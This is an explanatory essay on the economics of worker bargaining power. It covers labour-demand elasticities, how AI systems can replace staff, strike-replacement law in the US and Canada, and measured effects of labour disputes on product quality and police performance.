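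Take a group of workers who account for 10% of costs (*s* = 0.1) in an industry where η is 1.5, and suppose they win a 10% raise. Costs rise by 1%. In a competitive industry the price also rises by 1%, so sales fall by 1.5% and take 1.5% of the jobs with them. The rest depends on how easily employers can switch to capital:

- If σ is 0.2, employers replace another 1.8% of the workers. The total loss is 3.3%, which is an elasticity of 0.33.
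- If σ is 5, they replace another 45%. The total loss is 46.5%, which is an elasticity of 4.65.

The 46.5% is a linear approximation. The formula gives the effect of a very small raise, and a 10% raise works like a series of small ones, each removing a percentage of a workforce that has already shrunk. *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2006) gives an exact equation for the case where σ stays constant. With these numbers, it yields a loss of about 36%. When σ is 0.2, the exact loss is 3.1%, and the approximation is close.

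The group that is hard to replace gains over 6% in total pay, while the group that is easy to replace loses about 30%. Both values of σ are assumed for illustration.

The formula describes a raise across a whole industry. If only the heater firm's staff get a raise, customers can switch to its rivals, so η is higher. With η at 8 and σ still at 0.2, the elasticity of demand for their labor rises from 0.33 to 0.98. Staff at one firm are therefore usually in a weaker position than a union that covers the whole industry, even if their skills are just as rare.

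### When being cheap is a weakness

Marshall thought plasterers gained from being a small part of the cost of a house, since even a 50% raise would add little to the price. Hicks showed that a small share helps workers only when η is greater than σ. The formula can be rearranged as σ + *s*(η − σ), so a larger share raises the elasticity if η is above σ and lowers it if η is below σ. With η at 1.5, the elasticities are:

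| Labour's share of costs | Hard to replace (σ = 0.2) | Easy to replace (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 4.65 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 3.25 |

A firm needs only a little more of everything else to replace a group that accounts for a tenth of its costs. It would need far more to replace one that accounts for half, and each additional machine would be less useful than the one before.

The specialists who might restrain an executive, such as the heater firm's safety testers, usually account for a small part of a firm's costs. That gives them bargaining power while nothing can replace them, because meeting their demands costs the firm less than losing them. But if a machine can do their work well, their small share of costs also makes them easy to drop.

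Chirinko and Mallick found an error in Hicks's derivation. He treated labour's share of costs as fixed, but it changes with wages unless σ is 1. The formula still works for small raises if *s* is labour's current share. But the law about substitutes does not always hold, because a change in σ also changes *s*. Suppose customers are very sensitive to price (η = 4), and better machines raise σ from 0.5 to 1.5 while labour's share falls from 50% to 20%. The elasticity of demand for labour then falls from 2.25 to 2, because a raise for the workers who haven't been replaced has much less effect on the price.

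### Scarce computing power

When capital is in limited supply, the formula needs a fourth quantity, *e*, which is the percentage by which the supply of capital grows when its price rises by 1%. Hicks's full version is:

wage elasticity of labour demand = [σ(η + *e*) + *se*(η − σ)] ÷ [η + *e* − *s*(η − σ)]

If *e* is infinite, this reduces to the simple formula. Suppose an industry's costs are half staff and half computing power for AI systems, σ is 5 and η is 1.5. With unlimited computing power at the going price, the elasticity of demand for staff is 3.25. If the supply of computing power is fixed, so that *e* is 0, the elasticity is 2.31, because employers who try to replace staff bid up the price of computing, which ups up much of the saving. The staff are better off than they would be with unlimited computing power, but a raise would still eliminate so many jobs that their total pay would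 fall.

Scarce computing power protects staff less when they are a small share of costs. If the same staff were 10% of costs, the scarcity would lower the elasticity of demand for their work only from 4.65 to 4.05, because replacing them would take little extra computing power.

Scarce computing power is not reliable protection for staff at a single firm either. A heater firm can usually buy more computing power without affecting the price, so *e* is very large for it unless its supplier rations customers. Its staff benefit mainly if scarcity has already made computing expensive for everyone.

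### What economists have measured

Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch (2014), in *The Own-Wage Elasticity of Labor Demand*, collected 1,334 estimates from 151 studies covering many countries. The average elasticity was 0.55, meaning that a 10% raise cuts jobs by about 5.5% on average. The median was 0.42, and about 83% of the estimates lay between 0 and 1. Demand was more elastic for low-skilled workers, for people on temporary and other atypical contracts, and in countries with weak job protection. It also seems to have become more elastic over the decades.

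These figures have errors in both directions. Lichter and colleagues found signs that researchers and journals favour large effects, which would exaggerate the average. But fewer than a fifth of the studies tried to correct for the fact that wages rise when firms are hiring, which makes demand look less elastic than it is. Most of the estimates also hold output constant, so they leave out the jobs that firms cut when they sell less.

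The elasticity of substitution is harder to measure. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, found that published estimates for capital and labour average 0.9, but the average falls to 0.3 after corrections for publication bias and two problems with method. Capital as a whole has therefore been a poor substitute for labour as a whole. This average is weak evidence about any particular group of workers, such as safety testers, or about a new technology.

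Wage studies are also poor evidence of what a firm loses when one particular person leaves. Comparing firms that people left with firms where they stayed would mislead, because people often resign when a firm is in trouble. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at small German firms between 1980 and 2007. They included only full-time workers under 65 who had not been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each worker who died with a living worker of the same age, sex and education, with similar pay, at a firm of the same size, then compared what happened at the two sets of firms.

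After a worker died, the surviving colleagues' pay rose by about 0.6% (€187) in the following year, and they became slightly more likely to stay at the firm. If firms could replace anyone immediately, the death would not have affected their pay. Stole and Zwiebel's model predicts such a raise, but the effect was modest. Over five years, the extra pay for all the colleagues together came to about €4,200, or 13% of what the dead worker had earned in a year.

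Firms were slow to replace workers who died. For every death, they hired an extra 0.40 workers in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third.

Colleagues in the dead worker's broad occupation gained most, €224 in the first year compared with €152 for the rest. When a manager or someone in a highly skilled job died, colleagues in other occupations earned less afterwards, which suggests that their work had become less valuable to the firm. Managers and highly skilled workers seem to have been the hardest to replace, although the estimates for managers are imprecise. Colleagues' pay also rose more where few people nearby worked in the dead worker's occupation, but that difference could be due to chance.

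From these results, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's pay. Employers surveyed about hiring and training usually put the cost at about a month's pay, but they may not count the months in which a newcomer learns the job. The 278% depends heavily on the model used to calculate it. A simpler calculation, based on the raises firms paid to keep surviving staff, gives roughly one year's pay. Even that is a lot for an executive to spend on replacing one objector. But all the firms had between 3 and 30 full-time employees, and a large firm could probably cover for someone more easily.

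### Days and years

A firm has years to respond to a raise, whereas most strikes end within days or weeks. Marshall noted that he usually chose examples in which supply has time to adjust, and that his striking plasterers were an exception. In a week, the heater firm cannot design a new machine or teach anyone to write its control software. The σ for the same engineers may therefore be 0.2 during a strike and 5 over the next ten years. In the survey by Lichter and colleagues, too, long-run elasticities were larger than short-run ones.

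Joshua Angrist, who wrote the lecture notes, once measured how much Israeli employers depended on Palestinian day labourers, who did much of the country's building and farm work in the 1980s. The Intifada uprising repeatedly kept these labourers from getting to work, and he used the interruptions to estimate the demand for them. Demand was surprisingly inelastic, which gave the labourers potential market power. Angrist notes that they lost this power in the 1990s, when Israel let employers bring in workers from Thailand, Romania and elsewhere.

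A group can therefore win a strike and later lose its jobs because of it. The executive gives in because he has no alternative that week, then spends the next few years finding one. Staff who want a single concession, such as six more weeks of testing, run less of this risk than staff who want a permanent raise, because he has less reason to invest in avoiding a one-time expense. But if they strike every time he launches a heater, he will probably treat the expense as permanent.

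Some staff are in the opposite position. A week-long walkout by the people who design next year's heaters would not affect sales in the shops, but if they all resigned, the firm would have no new model. Similarly, a firm with a warehouse full of heaters can do without its assembly workers until the stock runs out. The law also determines whether employers can hire replacements for strikers.

AI systems could shorten the time a firm needs to replace its staff. A firm that wants a new machine usually has to order, install and adjust it, but it can rent an AI system that already exists. If the system does a task well and the task needs little connection to the firm's own records, an executive may have an alternative to the staff before a strike is over. If the work depends on knowledge that only the staff have, replacing them may still take years.

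### Bottlenecks

The formula treats labour as a single input, but an AI system may be able to do only part of someone's job. Task-based models therefore divide production into tasks and assign each one separately. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which follows the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo, firms choose between a worker and an AI system for each task based on cost. These models also include an elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is low, the slowest task becomes a bottleneck.

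Suppose the heater firm has eight software engineers who write code and two who test it, and every new heater needs both kinds of work. An AI system then takes over the writing, so the two testers determine how fast the firm can launch new models, though they account for only 2% of its costs. If σ is 0.1 for them and η is 1.5, the elasticity of demand for their work is about 0.13. A 50% raise would add only 1% to the firm's costs, so the chief executive would probably give them one, or the six extra weeks of testing if they preferred.

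Now suppose the system also learns to test, which raises σ to 5 and the elasticity to 4.93. The testers' small share of costs used to help them win their demands, but now it makes them easy to replace.

The testers may lose their advantage sooner than that. The eight engineers who used to write code may learn to test it, and if the testers' pay rises, automating their work becomes more profitable. An executive who finds testers troublesome can also order fewer tests, just as Marshall noted that people who find plasterers expensive can have less plaster in their houses. Shoppers won't buy a heater without a heating element, but they can't tell by looking whether it has passed a safety test. The testers are therefore a bottleneck only if a regulator, an insurer or the shops insist on the tests.

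People may still keep some tasks for a long time, because the last part of a job can be the most expensive to automate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) relates the share of labour that an AI model can replace to the task's difficulty and the accuracy it requires. When the task was sorting items into 500 categories, a 1% increase in training steps raised that share by 0.54% for a small system but by only 0.11% for a medium one. A firm facing such diminishing returns may automate most of a job and leave the hard cases to people, who could still withhold work the firm needs.

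### Estimates and assumptions about AI

Economists do not yet know how easily AI systems replace people inside firms. Much of the recent work assumes a value:

- *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, tries values of σ between 0.8 and 1.6 for AI and employees in registered firms. It has no direct estimates for Latin America to draw on, so it relies on indirect evidence about which occupations AI can affect.
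- *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses values of 0.5, 1 and 5 to illustrate the range from work in which people and AI need each other to work in which one easily replaces the other.
- *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* sets the limit on the share of tasks that AI could do at between 40% and 80%, based on studies that broke jobs down into tasks.

Even the narrow range from 0.8 to 1.6 doesn't settle whether a raise increases or reduces a group's total pay. For a group with 10% of costs and η at 1.5, it implies an elasticity of demand between 0.87 and 1.59, and a raise increases total pay only if that elasticity is below 1.

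The share of tasks that AI can do also overstates how many people it can replace. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* lists the costs of using AI in place of staff, including checking the output, connecting the system to the rest of the business, and bearing the legal liability for mistakes. Some of these costs create work for staff.

Estimates of σ from data remain uncertain. One task-based model from March 2026 puts the elasticity between tasks at 1.17, but the standard error is 1.64, so the true value could be zero. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI developers can replace research staff with computing power. If progress depends on total computing power, the estimate of σ is about 2.6, which makes the two good substitutes. But if progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest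 models, the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. In that case, more computing power would not easily replace staff, but an AI system that did their thinking might.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions against applying an economy-wide figure to a single firm, because substitution between AI and labour may be very different there. It also criticizes treating the ease of substitution (σ) as a fixed fact about technology, when it partly results from how firms organize work. An executive who has his engineers write down what they know is therefore raising σ, and he needs their help to do it.

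## Strikes and permanent replacement: law and statistics

How long an executive can hold out against a strike depends partly on whom the law lets him hire. In most rich countries, people who strike lawfully can expect to return to their jobs afterwards. American employers can often replace strikers permanently, and staff can take that threat seriously even if employers rarely carry it out.

### The right to strike and the Mackay rule

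The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to strike and forbids employers to fire them for it. Employees do not need a union to have this right. *The Right to Strike*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, gives the example of workers who walked out because their workplace was too cold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that their employer could not fire them.

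The Court had already weakened the right to strike in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio & Telegraph Co.* (1938). Mackay's telegraph operators struck in October 1935, including 60 of the 62 in San Francisco. The company flew in operators from its other offices, and the strike collapsed within days. Mackay then took back most of the strikers but refused to rehire five union activists. The union won the case because the Court held that this discrimination was illegal. But Justice Owen Roberts added that an employer who has broken no law may fill strikers' places to keep the business going, and need not dismiss the replacements when the strikers want to return. This remark became the rule, although the Court didn't need it to decide the case.

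What a striker risks now depends on the reason for the strike:

- **Economic strikers** want better pay, hours or working conditions. Their employer cannot fire them but can replace them permanently. A replaced striker is still legally an employee and has first claim on a suitable vacancy, which may never arise.
- **Unfair-labour-practice strikers** are protesting against something the Act forbids, such as punishing union members or refusing to bargain in good faith. They are entitled to their jobs back even if the employer has to dismiss the people who filled them.

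Unions therefore try to show that a walkout is about an unfair labour practice. The Board often rejects the claim, and Truthout notes that unions may wait years for a ruling. Workers have to decide whether to strike long before they know which rule applies to them.

Some strikes have no protection. An employer can fire people who strike in breach of a no-strike clause, occupy the workplace, or repeatedly strike and return to work. The Act also excludes supervisors, so the heater firm's chief executive can dismiss the head of engineering if she refuses to release the design. The Act covers her engineers, but it mainly protects action over employees' own pay and conditions. A tester who walks out because the heaters might burn her therefore has a stronger claim to protection than one who walks out because they might burn customers.

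Critics say there is no real difference between firing strikers and permanently replacing them, since they lose their jobs either way. OnLabor's *Right to Strike or Right to Quit* (2026) quotes a 1990 conference report, which concluded that where an employer can permanently replace strikers, "the right to strike does not exist". Permanent replacement can also destroy the union. Twelve months after a strike begins, replaced strikers can no longer vote on whether to keep the union, so the firm has a reason to prolong the dispute until only people who crossed the picket line can vote.

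Defenders of the rule reply that a strike is meant to test both sides. The Heritage Foundation's *Upsetting the Balance of U.S. Labor Law* argued that the prospect of replacement subjects unions to the same market discipline as employers. It added that most replaced strikers eventually get their jobs back, so only about 1% of strikers lose them for good. That figure answers the charge that employers routinely use strikes to get rid of staff, but it is a poor measure of how many people the risk deters from striking.

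French employers, by contrast, cannot fire people for striking lawfully or hire temporary workers to replace them, but they can give the strikers' work to staff who are not striking.

### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

The most famous mass replacement of strikers in American history did not rely on *Mackay*, because the strikers were federal employees, and federal law forbids them to strike.

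The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) represented the controllers of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The controllers complained of stress, long hours, understaffing and outdated equipment. In 1981 the union demanded a $10,000 raise for every controller, a four-day, 32-hour week, and better pensions. It had supported Ronald Reagan in the 1980 election and expected him to be sympathetic.

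About 13,000 controllers walked out on 3 August. Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, and when most stayed out he dismissed more than 11,000 of them. The government then stripped the union of its right to represent controllers. It also barred the strikers from working for the FAA, a ban that President Clinton lifted in 1993.

The strike stopped about 7,000 flights on the first day, roughly half the usual number. But the FAA had prepared. Supervisors, controllers who had not joined the strike, military controllers and retired staff ran the towers, and the FAA limited how many flights the airlines could schedule at the busiest airports. It said it would restore staffing within two years, but this took closer to ten. In 1987 the new controllers formed a union, which promised never to condone an illegal strike.

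Emerson's theory implies that the controllers had a good deal of power, because their skills were scarce and air travel depended on them. They lost partly because the government could manage with fewer flights for a while. A private airline that cut half its flights would have lost passengers to a rival, but the FAA had no rivals. Reagan could also bear years of expensive rebuilding, and the law allowed him to dismiss all the strikers at once. An executive in a competitive industry whose striking staff were as hard to replace would usually have been in a much weaker position.

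### How often employers replaced strikers

Unions believed that private employers had followed Reagan's example, and Congress considered banning permanent replacement. It asked its investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to find out how common the practice was. GAO took a sample of the strikes that began in 1985 and 1989 from the records of the federal mediation service. It included every strike at a bargaining unit of 1,000 or more workers and a random selection of smaller ones. Its staff then telephoned the employer and the union, and obtained information on 181 strikes from 1985 and 192 from 1989. Frazier (1991), in *Use of Permanent Strike Replacements*, gave Congress the main estimates:

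- Employers announced that they would hire permanent replacements in 31% of the 1985 strikes and 35% of the 1989 strikes.
- They actually hired them in about 17% of strikes in both years.
- They permanently replaced about 4% of all strikers.

Employers were therefore about twice as likely to threaten replacement as to carry it out. These estimates leave out airlines and railways, which come under a different law. GAO's full report, *Strikes and the Use of Permanent Strike Replacements* (1991), notes that Eastern, TWA and Continental had all hired permanent replacements in recent strikes.

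Cramton and Tracy (1998), in *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations*, studied large bargaining units through the whole of the 1980s. They linked 3,129 contract negotiations to 312 strikes, each at a unit of at least 1,000 workers, and searched newspapers and trade journals to find out what each employer had done. Employers hired replacements in 14.1% of the strikes:

| | No replacements | Temporary replacements | Permanent replacements |
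|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strikes | 85.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| Average length of strike | 32 days | 70 days | 217 days |
| Average operating capacity during the strike | 43% | 67% | 56% |

Employers may hire replacements because a strike is already dragging on, so the long strikes in the last column do not show that replacements prolong a strike. Some of the longest recorded strikes had also really ended when the firm replaced its workforce and stopped negotiating. Firms that hired nobody, shown in the first column, still ran at 43% of capacity on average, using managers, staff who kept working and, in some industries, machines that needed little attention. The figures measure how much the firms produced, and the quality may have been worse.

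Cramton and Tracy also estimated which workers were most at risk. A group with 2.2 more years of average work experience was 8 percentage points less likely to face replacements, which is consistent with the German study of workers' deaths, in which firms found skilled people hardest to replace. The risk was also slightly lower where local jobs were plentiful, though that effect was uncertain. The risk was about 8 points higher where a similar employer in the same state had used replacements in the past year, which suggests that executives learn from one another.

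Cramton and Tracy report an earlier study that found employers in New York used replacements in 61% of strikes between 1881 and 1886, but in only 1.5% between 1926 and 1931. The *Mackay* rule has been the same since 1938, so changes in how often employers use it must have other causes.

### Threats that leave no strike to count

Cramton and Tracy use a model to explain why the threat of replacement can weaken workers even when employers never carry it out. Suppose that a strike without replacements would end in a wage of $30 an hour, and that hiring replacements would let the firm force the wage down to $24. Recruiting and training the replacements would cost the firm the equivalent of $2 an hour over the life of the contract. A union that knows this will ask for $26, because the firm would rather replace its members than pay more. The firm agrees and replaces nobody, but the threat has cost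 the workers $4 an hour.

Now suppose that replacing the workers costs either $2 or $5 an hour, and only the firm knows which. The union can ask for $26, which the firm will accept in either case, or $29, which the firm will accept only if its cost is $5. If the union asks for $29 and the cost is $2, the firm will replace the strikers and the wage will fall to $24.

- If one firm in ten has the low cost, asking for $29 brings an average of $28.50. The union takes the gamble, and one firm in ten hires replacements.
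- If seven firms in ten have the low cost, asking for $29 brings only $25.50. The union asks for $26, and no firm hires replacements.

A researcher who counted replacements would find the practice common in the first case and absent in the second, even though the threat is much stronger there. GAO's sample has a similar limitation because it includes only disputes that led to strikes. Employers in the sample usually announced replacements only after the strike had begun. Perhaps employers rarely made early threats, or early threats prevented strikes.

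Workers who fear replacement can also stay at work under the old contract and put pressure on the firm by refusing overtime or following every rule to the letter. Cramton and Tracy call this a holdout. In their data, a union whose risk of replacement was 11 percentage points higher was 5 percentage points less likely to strike in a dispute with its employer. Holdouts cost both sides less than strikes do. They became much more common in the 1980s, but strike counts don't include them.

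Pay was the main issue in about 64% of the major strikes Cramton and Tracy studied, so these statistics are weak evidence of whether staff can stop an executive from doing something they object to for reasons other than pay.

### Did 1981 cause the fall in strikes?

Strikes fell by about 53%, from about 2,660 a year in the 1970s to 1,250 a year in the 1980s, according to Frazier. The fall was steeper among big strikes. The Roanoke Times reported in 1990 that strikes by 1,000 or more workers had averaged 289 a year in the 1970s and 52 a year in the previous five years.

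Many people blame Reagan's dismissal of the air traffic controllers for the increased use of permanent replacements. Cramton and Tracy estimated that the risk of replacement in a major strike was about 9 percentage points higher after the dismissal. In 1983 the copper company Phelps Dodge brought 1,300 permanent replacements into its Arizona mines under National Guard protection, and the replacements voted the union out. In 1987 International Paper began bringing permanent replacements into its mill at Jay, Maine, 13 days into a strike, and the union there later lost its right to represent the workers.

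A manager at the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, disputed the change, saying that threats of replacement had been common before 1980 and that unions and the media had invented the increase (Multinational Monitor 1991). In GAO's survey, however, 77% of union representatives and 45% of employers thought that permanent replacement had been rarer in the late 1970s than in the late 1980s. A third of the employers said they had no basis for an opinion. These answers are weak evidence because they came after ten years of publicity about the controllers, though the agreement of so many employers gives them some weight. Cramton and Tracy's figure of 9 points is not much stronger evidence, because their sample includes few strikes from before August 1981.

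Even if permanent replacement did become more common, it doesn't explain most of the fall in strikes. By the government's count, strikes by 1,000 or more workers had already fallen from 424 in 1974 to 187 in 1980, before Reagan acted. A deep recession followed in 1981 and 1982, when strikers would have struggled to find other work and employers could easily replace them. Foreign competition and the deregulation of trucking and airlines made it easier for customers to go elsewhere, which, by the Hicks-Marshall laws, weakens workers' bargaining power. Strikes also became rarer in much of western Europe during the 1980s, including in countries where employers could not permanently replace strikers.

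Cramton and Tracy estimated the effect of replacement by recalculating the negotiations of 1982 to 1989 as if the risk of replacement had stayed at its earlier level, which lowered the average risk from 11.8% to 3.3%. In this simulation, unions had fewer disputes but used strikes in a larger share of them. These effects nearly cancelled out, so strikes occurred in 12.6% of negotiations instead of 11.8%. Replacement could explain about half of the otherwise unexplained shift from strikes to holdouts, but very little of the fall in strikes.

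The simulation assumes that unions respond to the risk in their own industry and region, so it would miss part of the effect if the controllers' dismissal frightened every union equally. The controllers' strike probably changed how unions fought more than how often they had disputes.

### Recent threats

Researchers have not systematically counted replacement threats since GAO's survey, so the recent evidence consists of individual cases. OnLabor describes two in which strikers began returning to work after a threat. At an Eaton factory in Iowa in 2022, 55 of nearly 400 strikers reportedly crossed the picket line after the company said it would hire replacements. In 2025, some strikers at Butler Hospital in Rhode Island went back to work after the hospital said it would replace 800 strikers. A threat can therefore weaken a strike before the employer hires anyone, because each striker wonders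 whether the others will hold out.

A larger strike the same year had a less clear outcome. About 3,200 Boeing workers who build military aircraft and weapons around St Louis walked out in August 2025. In September Boeing said it would hire permanent replacements. The strike went on for another two months, which suggests the threat frightened the workers less than Boeing had hoped. In November they accepted a five-year contract with general raises of 24%. Apart from a larger signing bonus, it was similar to offers they had already rejected. Their skills probably protected them, since Boeing could not quickly train thousands of people to build fighter jets. But they had lost more than three months' pay for a modest improvement, and we cannot tell how many voted for the contract because they feared for their jobs.

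Boeing's strikers may not be unusual. Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers found that American strikes since the 1980s have, on average, brought strikers no clear gain in pay, whereas earlier strikes were usually followed by raises. The right to strike can still help workers, because a union may win its best contracts by threatening to strike without having to do it.

### What Canada's bans did

Bills to ban permanent replacement failed repeatedly in the US Congress, most narrowly in 1994, when opponents blocked one in the Senate. Canada offers better evidence of a ban's effects. Quebec banned most replacement workers in December 1977, and British Columbia and Ontario followed in the early 1990s, though Ontario later repealed its law.

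Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy examined more than 5,000 Canadian contracts negotiated between January 1967 and March 1993. Cramton and Tracy report that a ban on replacements raised the share of negotiations that led to a strike by 16 percentage points, roughly doubling it. Under a ban, strikes also lasted 34% longer and real wages were 11% higher. Workers seem to strike more often, and to win more from striking, when they cannot lose their jobs to replacements.

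These numbers have two limitations. The data end in March 1993, so they come almost entirely from Quebec, where other things about industrial relations were changing too. The Canadian bans also stopped firms from keeping production going with transferred staff or managers, so they took away more than the *Mackay* rule gives employers. Cramton and Tracy's simulation of an American ban predicted an increase in strikes of only 1.4 percentage points, and that estimate was imprecise. The wage result matters most for judging staff power, because wages also reflect threats that never led to a strike.

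In June 2025 Canada's Bill C-58 came into force, banning the use of replacement workers during strikes in federally regulated industries such as banks, ports and telecommunications. Previously, a union had to show that an employer was using replacements to undermine it. The new law lists the people an employer may not use to do strikers' work, including anyone hired after the union or the employer gives notice to bargain, and staff brought in from another workplace.

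The Canada Industrial Relations Board interpreted the list narrowly in its first full decision, in 2026. Montreal Gateway Terminals, which handles containers at the Port of Montreal, had used five people from its administrative offices to do the work of striking trucking office staff. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Board dismissed the union's complaint because the company had hired all five before the notice to bargain and they worked at the same address, and it did not matter when the company had trained them. The Board added that Parliament had not meant "to completely prohibit the use of replacement workers in every case".

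An executive who plans ahead can therefore train office staff to do the work of people who might strike. The strikers would still have more power than under the *Mackay* rule, because they would get their jobs back. But the ban protects strikers best when their work takes longer to learn than the strike lasts, and workers with such skills are already hard to replace.

A larger dispute tested British Columbia's law in the same year. More than 1,200 workers at Teck Resources' Highland Valley Copper mine went on strike on 24 October 2026. On 13 November the provincial labour board found that Teck had broken the rules four times. Two breaches involved workers Teck had promoted to supervisor after bargaining began. The others involved a retired employee who returned to work in the instrument shop and an outside contractor who cleared snow from a mine road. The board ordered Teck to stop. Investing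 News Network (2026) reported in late November that the union was pursuing about 47 other complaints. The mine was still producing and shipping copper, though at reduced capacity.

The union's president said the breaches proved that the company could not run the mine without the union's members. The breaches also show that a ban doesn't shut a mine down. Teck could lawfully use some of its existing staff, and the union had to police the rest one job at a time. By late November neither side had given way.

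### Bans on people and work done by software

These laws are worded as if only a person could take over a striker's work. The federal Canadian law forbids an employer to use "the services of any of the following persons" to do that work. An AI system is not a person, so if call-centre staff at a telephone company went on strike, the ban as written would probably not stop the company from using one to answer their calls. Neither the Montreal nor the Highland Valley ruling dealt with software, so nobody can be sure how a board would decide.

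A union could argue that the people who operate the system are doing the strikers' work. The argument might succeed against engineers from an outside supplier, or against a manager hired to run the system after bargaining began. It would probably fail against an existing employee at the same site, because the Montreal ruling allowed a firm to train its own staff for the work at any time.

Legislators could instead forbid a firm to pass strikers' duties to anyone or anything else. But many firms will already be using AI for part of those duties. A telephone company whose system normally answers half of all calls would presumably not have to switch it off during a strike, so the labour board would need to determine whether the system was answering more than usual. Canada's federal labour law separately requires unionized employers, in most cases, to give 120 days' notice of a technological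 change that affects a significant number of employees. The notice gives a union time to bargain over the system, but the rule was not designed for strikes, and a firm that installs a system between disputes can have it ready for the next one.

In the United States, replacing strikers with software would make the *Mackay* rule harsher. A replaced striker has first claim on a vacancy, and vacancies arise when replacements leave. Some people hired during a bitter strike will quit within a year or two, which lets some strikers return. An AI system that does the job adequately does not quit, so a striker could keep that claim indefinitely and never get an offer.

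## Measured effects of withheld effort and of independent managers

The strike figures from the 1980s show how much American firms produced while their staff were out, but not the quality of what they produced. Four later studies measured quality. Each compares a workplace in dispute with similar ones elsewhere before, during and after the dispute, to rule out causes that affected all of them. In all four, people outside the firm bore much of the harm, and often executives could not see it at the time.

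### Tyres from Decatur

In August 2000 Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres because the tread could come away from the steel belts at speed. American regulators linked the tyres they were investigating to 271 deaths. A disproportionate number of the defective tyres came from one plant, in Decatur, Illinois.

Early in 1994 the company, owned by the Japanese firm Bridgestone, demanded 30% lower pay for new staff and 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night. The workers struck in July, and the company brought in replacements, whom it later declared permanent. The union called off the strike in May 1995, but the company took strikers back only as it needed them, and the two sides did not sign a contract until December 1996.

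Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, compared Decatur's tyres with those from Wilson, North Carolina, which had no union, and Joliette, Quebec, whose workers went on strike but could not legally be replaced. Four years after production, a Decatur tyre made during the dispute was at least 15 times as likely as one from the other plants to have led to a claim for damage or injury. After allowing for the tyres' age, the number produced and Decatur's record in other years, they estimated that the dispute multiplied claims by about 4.4. They attributed more than 40 deaths to the additional faulty tyres.

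Firestone blamed the design of the Ford Explorer, which used most of these tyres, and Ford's advice to run them at low pressure. But Firestone's own laboratory tests, which ran each tyre at rising speed until it burst, used the same load, heat and pressure for every plant. The typical Decatur tyre made during the dispute burst sooner than three-quarters of the tyres from the other plants, though all of them passed the standard the test was meant to check.

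Inexperienced replacements cannot be the whole explanation for the bad tyres, and the strongest evidence is when the tyres were made. Complaints were high for tyres made in early 1994, when the company was demanding concessions and experienced union members still made every tyre. They were fairly low for tyres made in the first months of the strike, when managers and replacements ran the plant. The worst tyres were made in late 1995 and the first half of 1996, when returning strikers worked beside the people who had taken their jobs.

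Fatigue may explain some of the harm. The 12-hour shifts began during the strike, so they cannot have caused the first peak, but workers rotated between day and night until the dispute ended, and this could have contributed to the second. Some of the harm may also have come from staff following bad orders. Workers reportedly testified that they were ordered to pierce blisters in the tyres' sidewalls with an awl, and one said he had protested but done it. A dispute can damage a product by leaving staff in too weak a position to refuse such orders, as well as by making them careless.

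According to Quality Magazine's *Firestone Revisited*, Firestone accepted that manufacturing at Decatur was partly to blame but denied that labour strife was a factor. Krueger and Mas call their evidence circumstantial and warn against generalizing from one firm, which they could study only because the recall had made its records public. Their case is stronger because Decatur tyres that Firestone had not recalled also drew more complaints if they were made during the dispute.

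### Bulldozers at auction

Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, had a longer dispute. Its contract with the United Auto Workers expired in September 1991, and the union did not sign another until March 1998. The union held two long strikes, and between them it told members to follow instructions exactly and show no initiative at work.

Caterpillar builds many of the same models in the United States and abroad. In *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production*, Mas (2007) used records of 48,000 second-hand machines to compare American and foreign examples of the same model, built in the same year and auctioned in the same year. American machines normally sold for slightly more, but the price of those built during the labor dispute fell by about 5% relative to the foreign ones, or some $4,000 on an average machine. Owners were also about 30% more likely to resell them. Mas estimated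 the total loss at $400 million or more across roughly 100,000 machines.

Mas found the discount when he compared machines of the same model and year, but not in a looser comparison across all models. He attributes the difference to cuts in American production, which made some models scarcer and held up their prices. The matched comparison is more convincing because it removes most of that effect, and because the discount appears when the dispute starts and disappears around the time it ends.

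Independent appraisers who examined the machines also noticed a decline, but a much smaller one than the prices implied, so buyers apparently knew something that an inspection did not show. The discount also applied to years when the regular staff were at work, so Caterpillar's use of office workers and temporary hires cannot fully explain it. Mas notes a similar pattern in research on General Motors from 1983, in which plants that took longer to agree a contract made more cars that failed inspection.

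### Police officers who lost and nurses who walked out

New Jersey's police may not strike. From 1978 to 1996, if a town and its police union could not agree on pay, each normally submitted a final offer and an arbitrator had to choose one. The towns whose police won were much like those whose police lost, so the rulings are close to a natural experiment.

Mas (2006), in *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, followed 383 of these arbitration cases, with 197 towns that never went to arbitration as a further comparison. Over the next year, the number of crimes cleared by arrest rose by about 12% in towns where the police won relative to towns where they lost. The two sides' offers had differed by an average of only about 1.5 percentage points of salary. Clearances fell more when the award was further below the union's request, so officers seem to have reacted to disappointment as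 well as to the money.

Arrests changed for assault, robbery and property crime, where officers presumably have more choice about how hard to pursue a case, but not for murder or rape. People arrested in losing towns were also less likely to go to prison on the same charges, perhaps because officers gave prosecutors less help. Reported crime rose by about 5.5% after a loss, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that losing towns did worse than winning ones.

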